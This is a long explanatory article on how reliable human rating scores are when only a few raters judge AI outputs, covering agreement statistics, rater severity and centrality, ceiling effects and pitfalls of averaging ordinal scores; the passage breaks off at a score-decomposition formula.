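# Reliability of human rating scores in AI evaluation and training when raters are few

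## Rating scores and where AI developers use them

A rating score is a number that a person gives to something after judging its quality. AI developers depend on these scores because no instrument measures whether a summary is coherent or a piece of advice is useful, and automatic metrics do poorly on long texts. A rater reads what the system wrote and picks a category on a scale, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The developer then averages the scores from everyone who rated that text, often one person and seldom more than five. The average from a thousand raters might well be different. Researchers in educational testing have studied since the early twentieth century how large this difference is, what causes it, and whether statistics can correct for it. AI developers now face the same questions whenever they rank systems or train a model on human judgement.

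### One answer on the rating screen

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. Suppose the chatbot's developer wants that answer scored. The rating screen shows the citizen's question, the chatbot's reply and an instruction to rate factual accuracy from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The question and reply together are the *item*. Factual accuracy is the *criterion*, the quality the score should measure. (Psychometric papers often use "item" for the criterion instead.) The people who score the items are the *raters*; *K* is the number of raters who score each item, and *N* is the number of items. If three raters choose 5, 4 and 3, then K is 3 and the answer's score is 4.0. Doing the same for 200 answers takes 600 ratings.

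The categories form an *ordinal scale*, which means they have an order but nobody knows the distances between them. The step from "poor" to "fair" may be larger or smaller than the step from "good" to "excellent". Averaging treats all the steps as equal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calls this usually defensible when the scale has at least five categories with roughly even spacing, though few people check the spacing.

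The 4.0 is an estimate of the answer's *large-sample value*, the average score the answer would get from a very large number of raters from the same population.

Korn and Welty (2026), both at Google Research, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item (K), although their own simulations suggest that more than ten are often necessary. They cite no survey for the one-to-five figure, but Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did something close to one for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reading 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. Among the papers that gave a number of raters, the median was three; 32% used three and 20% used two. These figures count raters per *study*, and K can be lower. For example, five people coded the 284 papers for Mei and colleagues, but each took a separate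 batch, so K was 1 except for 105 papers that a lead author checked afterwards.

Scales are also only one of several formats. Of the same 284 papers, 22% used Likert scales (graded categories, such as 1 to 5), 21% used other numeric scales, 26% used yes/no judgements, and 22% used a choice between two outputs. A paper can use more than one format.

### Where the score goes

The most familiar use of rating scores is to compare systems. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists on simulated cases. Agreement between single raters was only moderate, but all four gave the AI a higher average score. Where the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs. A rater who marks everyone low lowers both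 sides' scores, so this harshness doesn't change which side scores higher. Four raters were therefore enough to establish which side did better on these cases, but not by how much, since the AI's lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another.

A newer use of human scores is to check automated judges. Many developers now have a large language model score outputs in place of people, and then need human scores to find out whether the model scores well. Mei and colleagues found people and models scoring the same criteria in 4% of the relevant papers at one large conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. When only a few people supply the reference scores, their disagreements make the reference less reliable. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests an assistant for student policy questions, had three raters score its answers from 0 to 2 before comparing their scores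 with a model's. The raters were unanimous on whether an answer kept to its source documents for 89.7% of the items. They were unanimous on correctness for only 55.8%, with at least one rater differing on 19 of 43 answers. The paper calls the human consensus a stable reference, which seems right for the first criterion. On correctness, a model that departs from the consensus on one of those 19 answers may be doing no worse than the human rater who did the same.

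Agreement figures also depend on how the developer handles ties. *RealityBench* (2026) compares an automated scorer of images of physical work with the majority of human raters and finds agreement on 82% of 95 images, excluding ties. This exclusion removes images on which people were most divided, so the 82% describes the easier part of the set.

Finally, developers can use scores to train a model. The standard method for training language models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its usual process in four steps. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, though a developer may collect scores on a scale instead. Second, if more than one person judged an output, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer uses the combined judgements to train a *reward model*, which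 can assign a score to any output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. The developer no longer consults the raters at this stage, and any peculiarities in those few people's judgements can affect the scores that the reward model gives to outputs no person has rated.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether other raters would give the same score, and *validity* is whether the score measures the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable even though its readings are always wrong.

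The chatbot's answer about the government scheme is a similar case. Tallam imagines one reviewer who passes it because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another who fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. If the developer resolved the disagreement by telling raters to judge only the statements in the answer, fifty raters could all give it a 5. The large-sample value would then be 5.0, and three raters would estimate it without error, even though a citizen who followed the advice would still miss the deadline.

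Random error shrinks as the number of raters, K, grows, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Adding raters does not reduce an error that they all share. If everyone in the population prefers longer answers, the average score will favor them as much with a thousand raters as with three. More raters bring the average closer to the large-sample value, which helps only to the extent that this value is worth knowing.

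### Coefficients of agreement

Researchers usually put reliability into a single number. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score. But two people who pick at random will also agree now and then, and more often the fewer categories they use. *Cohen's kappa* takes this chance agreement out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement that would arise if each rater kept their own proportions of 1s, 2s and so on but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether the two scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale or by the square of that distance. With the squared version, called quadratic weights, a 1 against a 5 counts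 sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled across items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between scores, which affects the result. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, alpha for correctness is 0.687 with an ordinal distance. Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, is lower on the same scores because the raters often split between 1 and 2, which it counts as full disagreement.

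The single-rater form of the *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from real differences between items. It is the same as single-rater reliability, or R1. If items differ with a variance of 0.5 and everything else (strict raters, lenient raters, plain noise) adds another 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5. One version counts a rater's constant strictness as error and another leaves it out, so two raters who always differ by exactly one point get a perfect value only on the second. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, quadratically weighted kappa is an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

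They also share a behaviour that surprises people. When nearly all scores fall into one category, the coefficients can drop to zero or below while the raters agree almost all the time. Take two raters who each score two sets of 100 answers from 1 to 5 and happen to use only 4s and 5s:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Both give 4 | 0 | 45 |
| One gives 4, the other 5 (five each way) | 10 | 10 |
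| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC2 (quadratic weights) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In set A, each rater gives 95% of the answers a score of 5. Two people who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the answers, slightly more than the real raters' 90%. In set B, chance agreement is only 50%, so 90% agreement is far better than chance.

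Published studies regularly report high raw agreement alongside low chance-corrected agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of machine-extracted legal reasoning, two annotators gave identical scores on 78.6% of the items and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases and for another on which they agreed in all 14. (The second zero must be a convention, because kappa under perfect agreement is 1, or undefined if every score is the same, since the formula is then zero divided by zero.) Raw agreement and alpha can also rank tasks differently. In *RealityBench*, one task with 88% raw agreement has an alpha of 0.53, and another with 78% has an alpha of 0.56.

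Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and a popular remedy is Gwet's AC2, a coefficient whose chance term shrinks when most scores fall in one category. *ChemExplain* (2026) and *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) both favor AC2, arguing that kappa and alpha are deceptively low for skewed scores. That argument is only half convincing. In set A, each rater marked down five answers, with none in common. These ratings are useless for identifying *which* answers are weaker, and −0.05 describes that accurately. They are still adequate evidence that nearly all the answers are good, and raw agreement or AC2 describes them better for that purpose. AC2 barely differs between the two sets, although the raters in set B marked down mostly the same answers. A developer who wants to rank outputs or train on the differences between them should therefore worry about a low kappa even when AC2 is high. *Some common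 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal labels for kappa values do not apply to Gwet's coefficients, so the two can't be read on one scale.

### Is disagreement error?

Using any of these coefficients assumes that agreement is desirable, which makes sense if there is something for raters to agree on. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of scores, models an observed score as a true score plus an error. On this view, an answer has a quality that each rater perceives imperfectly, and the average over many raters approaches that quality as their errors cancel.

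Others deny that every criterion has a single true score, or think that looking for one discards interesting information about how raters disagree. Korn and Welty criticise what they call the "single truth" paradigm. Their simulations use data on toxicity, safety and offensiveness, among other subjects. In such data, two comments can have the same majority label even though raters were nearly unanimous about one and split over the other. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, repeat a milder argument from earlier work, that language is so varied that maximising agreement may be the wrong goal.

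If ten raters score how offensive a joke is, and five choose 1 and five choose 5, the average is 3.0, a score that nobody gave. Coyne argues that whether this average is a good summary depends on which of three roles the raters are there to fill.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They chose raters partly for agreeing with them, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Disagreement counts as noise under extension, so if the developer finds the joke harmless, the five raters who chose 5 got it wrong, and the developer may overrule them, drop them or correct their scores.

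Under *evidence*, raters tell the developer something the developer does not already know, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. If it is a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is right, disagreement still means that somebody is mistaken. Taking an average or a majority is then a sensible way to cancel mistakes, and removing a rater's habitual strictness is legitimate because the dose does not depend on it. If the evidence concerns what a community thinks, the five-to-five split is the finding, and an average of 3.0 would hide it, since a community whose members all find the joke mildly offensive would have the same average. For this purpose, Coyne advises against agreement coefficients altogether and wants a measure that keeps the proportions.

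In the third role, *authority*, a representative group of raters decides how the system ought to behave, somewhat like a small legislature. Their judgements count because of who they are. Averaging their scores is then one voting rule among several and has to be justified as fair. Coyne's examples include "jury learning", in which the developer states openly which groups should determine a classifier's output and in what proportions.

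The same reasoning applies to statistical corrections. Suppose one rater scores every joke as more offensive than other raters do, and a program subtracts the difference. She may feel what the others feel and merely use higher numbers, or she may really be more offended, and her scores can be identical in either case. If she merely uses higher numbers, the subtraction corrects her scores under any of the three roles. If she really is more offended, the subtraction is still harmless under extension, where the aim is not to record her feelings. But in a survey of community opinion it removes part of that opinion, and under authority it changes a vote.

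Developers could reduce the uncertainty by telling raters which role they have, but according to Coyne most do not. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" has to guess whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or her own. Coyne suspects that this accounts for part of the low agreement in the literature, which is plausible but untested. He proposes splitting a broad criterion into parts and giving each part its own procedure. For the chatbot's answer, the accuracy of the eligibility rules is a matter of fact, while whether the tone is condescending depends on the community. The same adjustment to the scores could therefore be sound for accuracy and wrong for tone, even when the same raters score both.

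### How often studies report agreement

Judging a published average requires at least the number of raters and some measure of their agreement. An analysis of 284 papers by Mei and colleagues, mentioned in Tallam's article, found that 46% reported agreement. Among papers with more than one rater, the share was 51%. About 30% explained how they handled disagreement, most often by majority vote (38% of those), then averaging (24%) or discussion until consensus (17%). While 77% gave the number of raters, only 9% reported a standard error, confidence interval or similar statistic for their human results, and none calculated in advance how many items they needed.

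Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so actual practice is probably somewhat worse. Their own coding was not very reliable either. On five trial papers, their coders agreed 81% of the time on yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, but a sample paragraph later in the same paper gives 73% and 0.54. The 46% could easily be off by a few points.

Older counts are lower. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a review in which 18% of 135 text-generation papers included an analysis of agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found one in 12 of 44 papers on long summaries, or 27%. The three reviews sampled different kinds of paper, which may explain part of the rise from 18% to 46%. *LongEval* also found that two of its 44 papers had released the raw human ratings, from which a reader could calculate any of these coefficients or try a correction.

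## How individual raters use a rating scale

Two raters can think equally well of an answer and still score it differently, because a label such as "excellent" does not specify how good an answer must be to earn a 5. Each rater decides that for herself, and her standard may change from one day to the next.

### The threshold model

The *threshold model* divides a rating into two steps. The rater first forms an impression of the item's quality, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line. She then reports the category that contains her impression. The borders between neighbouring categories are her *thresholds*, and a 5-point scale has four of them, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$. If $q$ is the item's quality and $e$ is the noise in her perception, then

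$$x = q + e, \qquad \text{score} = k \ \text{ when } \ \tau_{k-1} < x \le \tau_k$$

A score of 1 covers everything up to $\tau_1$, and a score of 5 covers everything above $\tau_4$. The zero point and the unit of quality are arbitrary.

Leave out the noise for a moment and take two answers, one of quality 0 and one of quality 2. Three imaginary raters, Ruth, Omar and Ines, perceive both answers accurately but have different thresholds:

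| Rater | Thresholds | Score at quality 0 | Score at quality 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Omar | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ines | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Omar's thresholds are twice as far from the centre as Ruth's, so an answer has to be very good or very bad before he leaves the middle of the scale. This is called *centrality*. Ines has Ruth's thresholds shifted up by 1, so she requires higher quality for each score. This is called *severity*. Her severity lowers both answers' scores by a point, so the gap between them stays at 2. Omar's centrality leaves the middling answer at 3 and reduces the gap from 2 to 1. The opposite of severity is *leniency*, where every threshold is shifted down. The opposite of centrality is *extremity*, where the thresholds are closer together. A rater with thresholds at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75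 would give an answer of quality 1 a 5, while Ruth would give it a 4.

These habits affect a comparison of two systems differently. If Ines scored all the answers from one system and Ruth all the answers from the other, Ines's system would look about a point worse than it is. If both raters scored both systems, Ines's severity would cancel out when the developer subtracted one system's average from the other's. Omar's centrality would still distort the comparison, because it shrinks the difference between the averages. Centrality may be why the AI's lead over the human audiologists varied so much from one rater to another. The raters may also have disagreed about how much better the AI was.

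We can't tell from scores alone whether a rater has unusual thresholds or perceives the answers differently. Raising all of her thresholds by 1 has the same effect on her scores as making every answer seem 1 unit worse to her. Doubling her thresholds has the same effect as halving every quality she perceives, noise included. "Severity" and "centrality" therefore describe patterns in the scores, and a rater who rates every joke as more offensive than others do may have unusual thresholds or unusual feelings.

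Now put the noise back. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a rater scores an item above category $k$ is

$$P(\text{score} > k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this version *ordered probit*. Adding the four probabilities to 1 gives the item's average score from that rater over many imaginary repetitions.

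Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, which is also the distance between Ruth's neighbouring thresholds. She then scores the answer of quality 0 as 3 in 38% of ratings, as 2 or 4 in 24% each, and as 1 or 5 in 7% each. She scores the answer of quality 2 as 5 in 69% of ratings. Its average score is 4.62, because her errors can lower its score but can't raise it above 5. Her average gap between the two answers therefore falls from 2 to 1.62.

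### Four people and 168 images

Severity shows most clearly when several people score the same items. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied image generators that write a plan before drawing. Four annotators rated the same 168 images from 0 to 2 on how well each one showed its intended object. Each annotator's average score fell between 0.82 for the lowest and 1.26 for the highest.

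A difference of 0.44 is 22% of that scale's range, equivalent to 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The images can't explain it, since all the annotators saw the same ones, and with 168 images, chance would shift the difference between two annotators by about 0.1 at most. On average, any two annotators gave the same label to 57.6% of the images, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.35. Part of this disagreement must come from differences in strictness, because two annotators whose averages differ by 0.44 on a scale of whole numbers must have labeled many images differently.

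Xu and colleagues used a design for their main human check that cancels out each annotator's strictness. Two annotators scored images for 40 new prompts, each under four conditions, and the researchers subtracted each annotator's score for the image drawn without a plan from their score for the image drawn with one. When the generator received a correct description of the object, one annotator's scores rose by 0.475 and the other's by 0.700. These figures have standard errors of about 0.14, so the gap between them may reflect a real difference in how the two people spread their scores, or it may be chance. Forty prompts are enough to show that both annotators saw an improvement but too few to measure either annotator's centrality.

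### Different scores from the same person

Because of the noise term, a rater who scores the same item twice will often give it different scores. With the numbers above, Ruth's two scores match only 27% of the time for the answer of quality 0. They match 54% of the time for the answer of quality 2, because so many of her impressions of it fall in the top category.

Few datasets include repeat ratings by the same person, since developers seldom pay someone to rate the same output again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, chose PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, because it contains some. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. One person gave an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache both an 89 and a 15. Neither severity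 nor a difference in values between people can account for these gaps, because each occurs within a single rater's scores.

It is uncertain how often raters score the same content differently. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same annotator had scored, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by 15 points or more. Only 44 of those 136 pairs matched exactly in prompt, reply and model. The average gap among the 44 was 35 points, but these pairs had already been chosen for a gap of at least 15, so they can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical content. The conversation before the exchange may also have differed, and a polite greeting could reasonably seem worse in the middle of a chat than at the start. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her own pairs.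 This is compatible with the overall rate of 19.9% only if some annotators contributed many consistent pairs, so neither figure describes a typical rater well.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by cause and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", in which the rater formed an opinion on the spot and different considerations came to mind each time. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to judge whether a celebrity is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. Of the other five, four appeared to be mistakes and one was a real but unsettled opinion. The threshold model would treat all 44 as noise in $x$, but the cause affects what a developer can do. A clearer instruction might make ratings of the celebrity response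 more consistent, but it won't give raters a firm view of "Hi there!". The counts are uncertain because the coders used the type of content as one of their criteria, which helps explain why all 18 cases with generic content were classed as non-attitudes.

A rater's score can also depend on how a prompt is worded. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave a 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are a small sample, though, and raters might disagree that the paired prompts are equivalent.

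Annotators who were more consistent also gave higher harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent annotators tend to be permissive, so removing them would correct a bias. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But the scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern. An annotator who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to differ from herself by 15 points, however carelessly she reads, just as Ruth repeats her score more often on the better answer. Filtering for consistency may therefore partly select annotators who rate harm more severely.

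### Why score differences shrink

*Scale compression* means that scores differ by less than the quality of the rated items does. Omar's centrality, his tendency to favour the middle of the scale, is one cause. Three other causes can occur even when no rater favours the middle.

Raters can't score above the top of the scale or below the bottom, so they may give the same score to items that differ in quality. Ruth gives a 5 to an answer of quality 2 and also to one of quality 3. Ines, whose thresholds are higher, gives them a 4 and a 5. A severe rater can thus be more informative than a typical one when most of the items are good, and a lenient rater can be more informative when most are bad.

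The main results of Xu and colleagues show how much a scale's ceiling can affect a conclusion. They used an automated judge with the same 0–2 scale and grouped the prompts by the score of a first image made without a plan. Where that image scored 0, letting the generator write a plan raised the score of a second image by 0.61. Where it scored 2, the plan changed the second image's score by −0.07. They conclude that plans help only where the generator would otherwise fail. That may be true, but the top score covers any image that "clearly and correctly depicts" the object, so a better picture of the right object can't score higher. Where the first image had scored 2, second images made without a plan already averaged 1.88, so no plan could have raised the average by more than 0.12.

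To allow for the ceiling when comparing two benchmarks, the researchers divide each gain by the room left for improvement. On the first benchmark, the average score without a plan was 1.118 points below the maximum, and plans closed 35.1% of that gap. On the second, which is scored from 0 to 1, the gap was only 0.120, and plans closed 19.4% of it. By this measure, plans helped 1.8 times as much on the first benchmark. Dividing each gain by the full range of its scale would have given a ratio of 8.5.

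Another cause is having too few categories. If Ruth could answer only yes or no, with a threshold at 0.5, she would say yes to answers of quality 1, 2 and 3. When ratings are noisy, averaging many of them can reveal differences smaller than one category, which a single rating can't do. Without noise, Ruth would always give a 3 to both an answer of quality 0 and one of quality 0.4. With noise of 1, their averages over many ratings are 3.0 and 3.38, because the better answer crosses the next threshold more often.

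The last cause is disagreement between raters. An average reaches 5 only if everybody gives a 5, so any disagreement about an excellent item pulls its average towards the middle, and the same happens at the bottom. Suppose that every rater has Ruth's thresholds and her noise, but that each shifts all four thresholds up or down by a personal amount, normally distributed with standard deviation $\omega$. The average over the whole population of raters is then

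$$\bar{s}(q) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - \tau_k}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \omega^2}}\right)$$

If the raters also differ in severity, with $\omega = 1$, the answer of quality 2 averages 4.45 and the answer of quality 0 still averages 3. The gap between them is now 1.45, compared with 1.62 with noise alone and 2 with perfect perception and shared thresholds.

Hiring more raters doesn't undo the compression, because 4.45 is the average the answer would approach with a large number of them. Within one criterion, the compression is fairly harmless, since the formula still gives a better item a higher average. It can mislead a developer who compares scores across criteria, because half a point on a contentious criterion such as tone may reflect a larger difference in quality than half a point on grammar, where raters mostly agree.

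### When averages mislead

Because averaging treats all the steps of a scale as equal, it can hide a difference between two systems, create one, or reverse it. Suppose that a noiseless Ruth scores two answers from each of four systems:

| System | Quality of its two answers | Average quality | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0 and 3 | 1.5 | 3 and 5 | 4.0 |
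| C | −1 and 3 | 1.0 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 |
| D | −1 and 3.5 | 1.25 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 |

B's answers are better than A's on average, but the two systems get the same score. C's answers are exactly as good as A's on average and D's are better, but both systems score half a point lower than A. A benefits because its answers are uniform in quality. Each of the other systems has one outstanding answer and some weaker ones. The scale's maximum limits the credit the outstanding answer gets, while the weaker answers lower the system's score by the full amount.

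*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) demonstrated all three errors and found that psychologists almost never guard against them. In its survey of three psychology journals, every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as evenly spaced numbers. The lecture notes *Ordinal Models* put the number of articles at 68. One of the paper's examples compares viewers' ratings of two films. An analysis of the average ratings strongly favoured one film, while an ordered-probit model strongly favoured the other and reproduced the actual spread of ratings much better.

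An ordered-probit analysis estimates the thresholds along with an average and a spread for each film, so it can account for ratings in the top category that may reflect opinions far above its threshold. It assumes that the underlying opinions follow a normal curve, and the "average quality" it reports is measured on the scale that this assumption creates. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a tutorial chapter on these models, points out that the cumulative normal curve changes fastest in the middle and flattens in the tails. Near the ends of a rating scale, a small change in the observed percentages can therefore imply a large change in the estimated quality, and with few ratings those percentages are unreliable.

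Researchers disagree about how often ordinary averages mislead. Jones (2021) notes that researchers have long analysed scales with five or more levels by ordinary linear regression "with little loss in interpretation and fit", but adds that recent demonstrations have found serious errors. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) agree that the errors can be serious and provide a tutorial, with free software, on the alternative, ordinal regression. Both positions can be right, depending on the scores. Averaging will usually rank two systems correctly if their scores are similarly spread and away from the ends of the scale. It may rank them wrongly when one system's scores vary much more than the other's, or when many scores are at one end of the scale, and both situations are common with AI outputs.

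A developer can check for the problem without fitting a model by comparing, for each category, the share of each system's answers that scored in that category or higher. If one system's share is at least as high in every category, no choice of spacing between categories can rank it lower. System A fails this check against C. All of A's answers score 4 or higher and only half of C's do, but half of C's answers score 5 and none of A's do. C ranks higher if the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than the two steps from 2 to 4, and the scores don't show whether it is.

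Some evidence suggests that the steps between real raters' scores are uneven. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used a dataset in which people of different ethnicities, ages and genders scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters had also marked each image safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of images that the trained raters had marked unsafe. If higher scores reflect greater harm as defined by the guidelines, this share should rise as the score goes from 0 to 4.

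It rose least steadily among East Asian and Latinx raters. Among East Asian raters as a whole, it did not consistently rise between a score of 1 and a score of 3. Averaging the scores would add two points of harm for an image scored 3 instead of 1, even though such images were not reliably worse under the guidelines. These groups separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as the others did, but differed from the guidelines in their finer gradations of harm.

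Raters could produce this result by using the middle categories loosely, or by using them carefully to record a different view of what is harmful. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the combined scores of all the other groups instead of the guidelines, the groups of Black raters ranked lowest on both the gradations and the basic separation, though they had not stood out when compared with the guidelines. A group's apparent skill with the scale therefore depends on whose judgement it is compared with, and the researchers warn against using their measures to exclude any group.

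### How many categories to offer

The threshold model gives a rough idea of how much a longer scale can add. If the quality a rater perceives is normally distributed across items, and her thresholds are evenly spaced over the range where most items fall, a yes/no answer captures about 64% of the variance in what she perceived. Three categories capture about 80%, five about 91% and seven about 95%. More categories can add at most another 5%. These figures measure only the loss in turning a perception into a number, and exclude the noise in the perception itself, which a longer scale does not reduce.

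They also assume that the rater uses the whole scale. Omar has five categories, but if all the items lie between −3 and 3, he effectively uses only three. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 would require 100 thresholds, and the repeated ratings in PRISM suggest that people do not keep that many consistent.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as judging toxicity and rating summaries. Six language models also scored the items. The table gives three intraclass correlations: the reliability of the students' average score, the single-rater reliability this implies, and the agreement between the students' average and the models' average.

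| Scale | Average of 12 students | One student (calculated) | Students against models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale for its agreement with the models, but the evidence for this is weak. If scale length affected reliability, reliability should presumably rise or fall steadily as the scale gets longer. Instead it was lowest on the middle scale, 0–10, and almost as high on the longest scale as on the shortest. The drop at 0–10 also came mostly from the six men, whose reliability went from 0.904 to 0.836 and back to 0.898, while the six women's hardly changed across the three scales (0.933, 0.932 and 0.920). One or two men having a bad session could account for the drop.

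The most reliable scale also varied with the task. The students were most reliable on 0–100 when rating summaries (0.963, against 0.930 on 0–5) and on 0–5 when judging whether answers were true (0.881, against 0.826 on 0–100). With 25 items per task, some of this variation must be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't test the effect of the number of categories, because the students could give fractional scores on every scale. A rater who can write 3.7 out of 5 has as many options as one who can write 74 out of 100. The scales differed in the range of their numbers, which seems to matter little. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies of machine-written language in which people agreed more on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse or yes/no ones. This fits the calculation above, in which most of the benefit comes from the first few categories.

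### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Raters differ in their thresholds, but developers can avoid thresholds by asking raters which of two answers is better. A rater's severity then doesn't affect her judgment. Many developers collect comparisons because they believe them to be more reliable than scores.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared rating replies individually with choosing between them by having the same people do both. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, rated each reply they received from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the same replies in pairs and chose the better one, or neither. If they chose one, they also said whether it was a little or much better.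 Two people judged each conversation, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Two people scoring the same reply gave it the same score in 35.7% of cases. They were one point apart in 36.3%, two points apart in 18%, and three or four apart in 9.8%. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, so comparing replies did not make people agree more. The annotators as a group used the five categories fairly evenly. Individual raters may still show centrality, because some keeping to the middle and others keeping to the ends can together produce an even spread.

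The researchers then compared each annotator's scores with her own direct choices. Someone who scores one reply 4 and another 2 should choose the first when she sees them together. The preference implied by a person's scores matched her direct choice in 60% of cases, while two different people making direct choices agreed in 59%. After correction for chance, people agreed with themselves somewhat more than with others, with a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40. Still, changing the form of the question produced about as much disagreement within one rater as there was between two raters answering the same form.

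Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the conversations raters disagreed about in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed about in the other. The size of the disagreement over a conversation in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. The lists of conversations with the widest disagreements in each format had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. They conclude that the difficulty of a rating depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

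The data don't fully support that conclusion. With two raters per conversation, the gap between their scores is a very noisy measure of how ambiguous the conversation is. Two people with Ruth's thresholds and noise will sometimes give an ordinary answer a 2 and a 5, and on another day they would both give it a 3. The lists of troublesome conversations might have overlapped only a little even if the annotators had used the same format twice, and without such a repeat there is no same-format overlap to compare with the 0.25. Chance alone would have produced about 0.11, so some conversations do seem harder than others in both formats.

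The same noise undermines a popular way of cleaning data. Dropping every reply on which the two scores differed by three or more raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70, and the researchers suggest that developers could train on the remaining replies. But removing the largest disagreements has to raise a measure of agreement, whether or not the discarded replies were ambiguous. The filtering also barely improved raters' consistency with themselves, as their scores matched their own direct choices in 62% of cases, up from 60%.

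## How far an average from a few raters lies from the large-sample value

Averaging several raters' scores cancels part of their severity and noise, and the error that remains depends on the number of raters. A developer can calculate the likely size of this error without hiring a thousand people to find the large-sample value.

### The parts of a score

The usual model treats each score as a sum of four parts. If $y_{ir}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives item $i$, then

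$$y_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + e_{ir}$$

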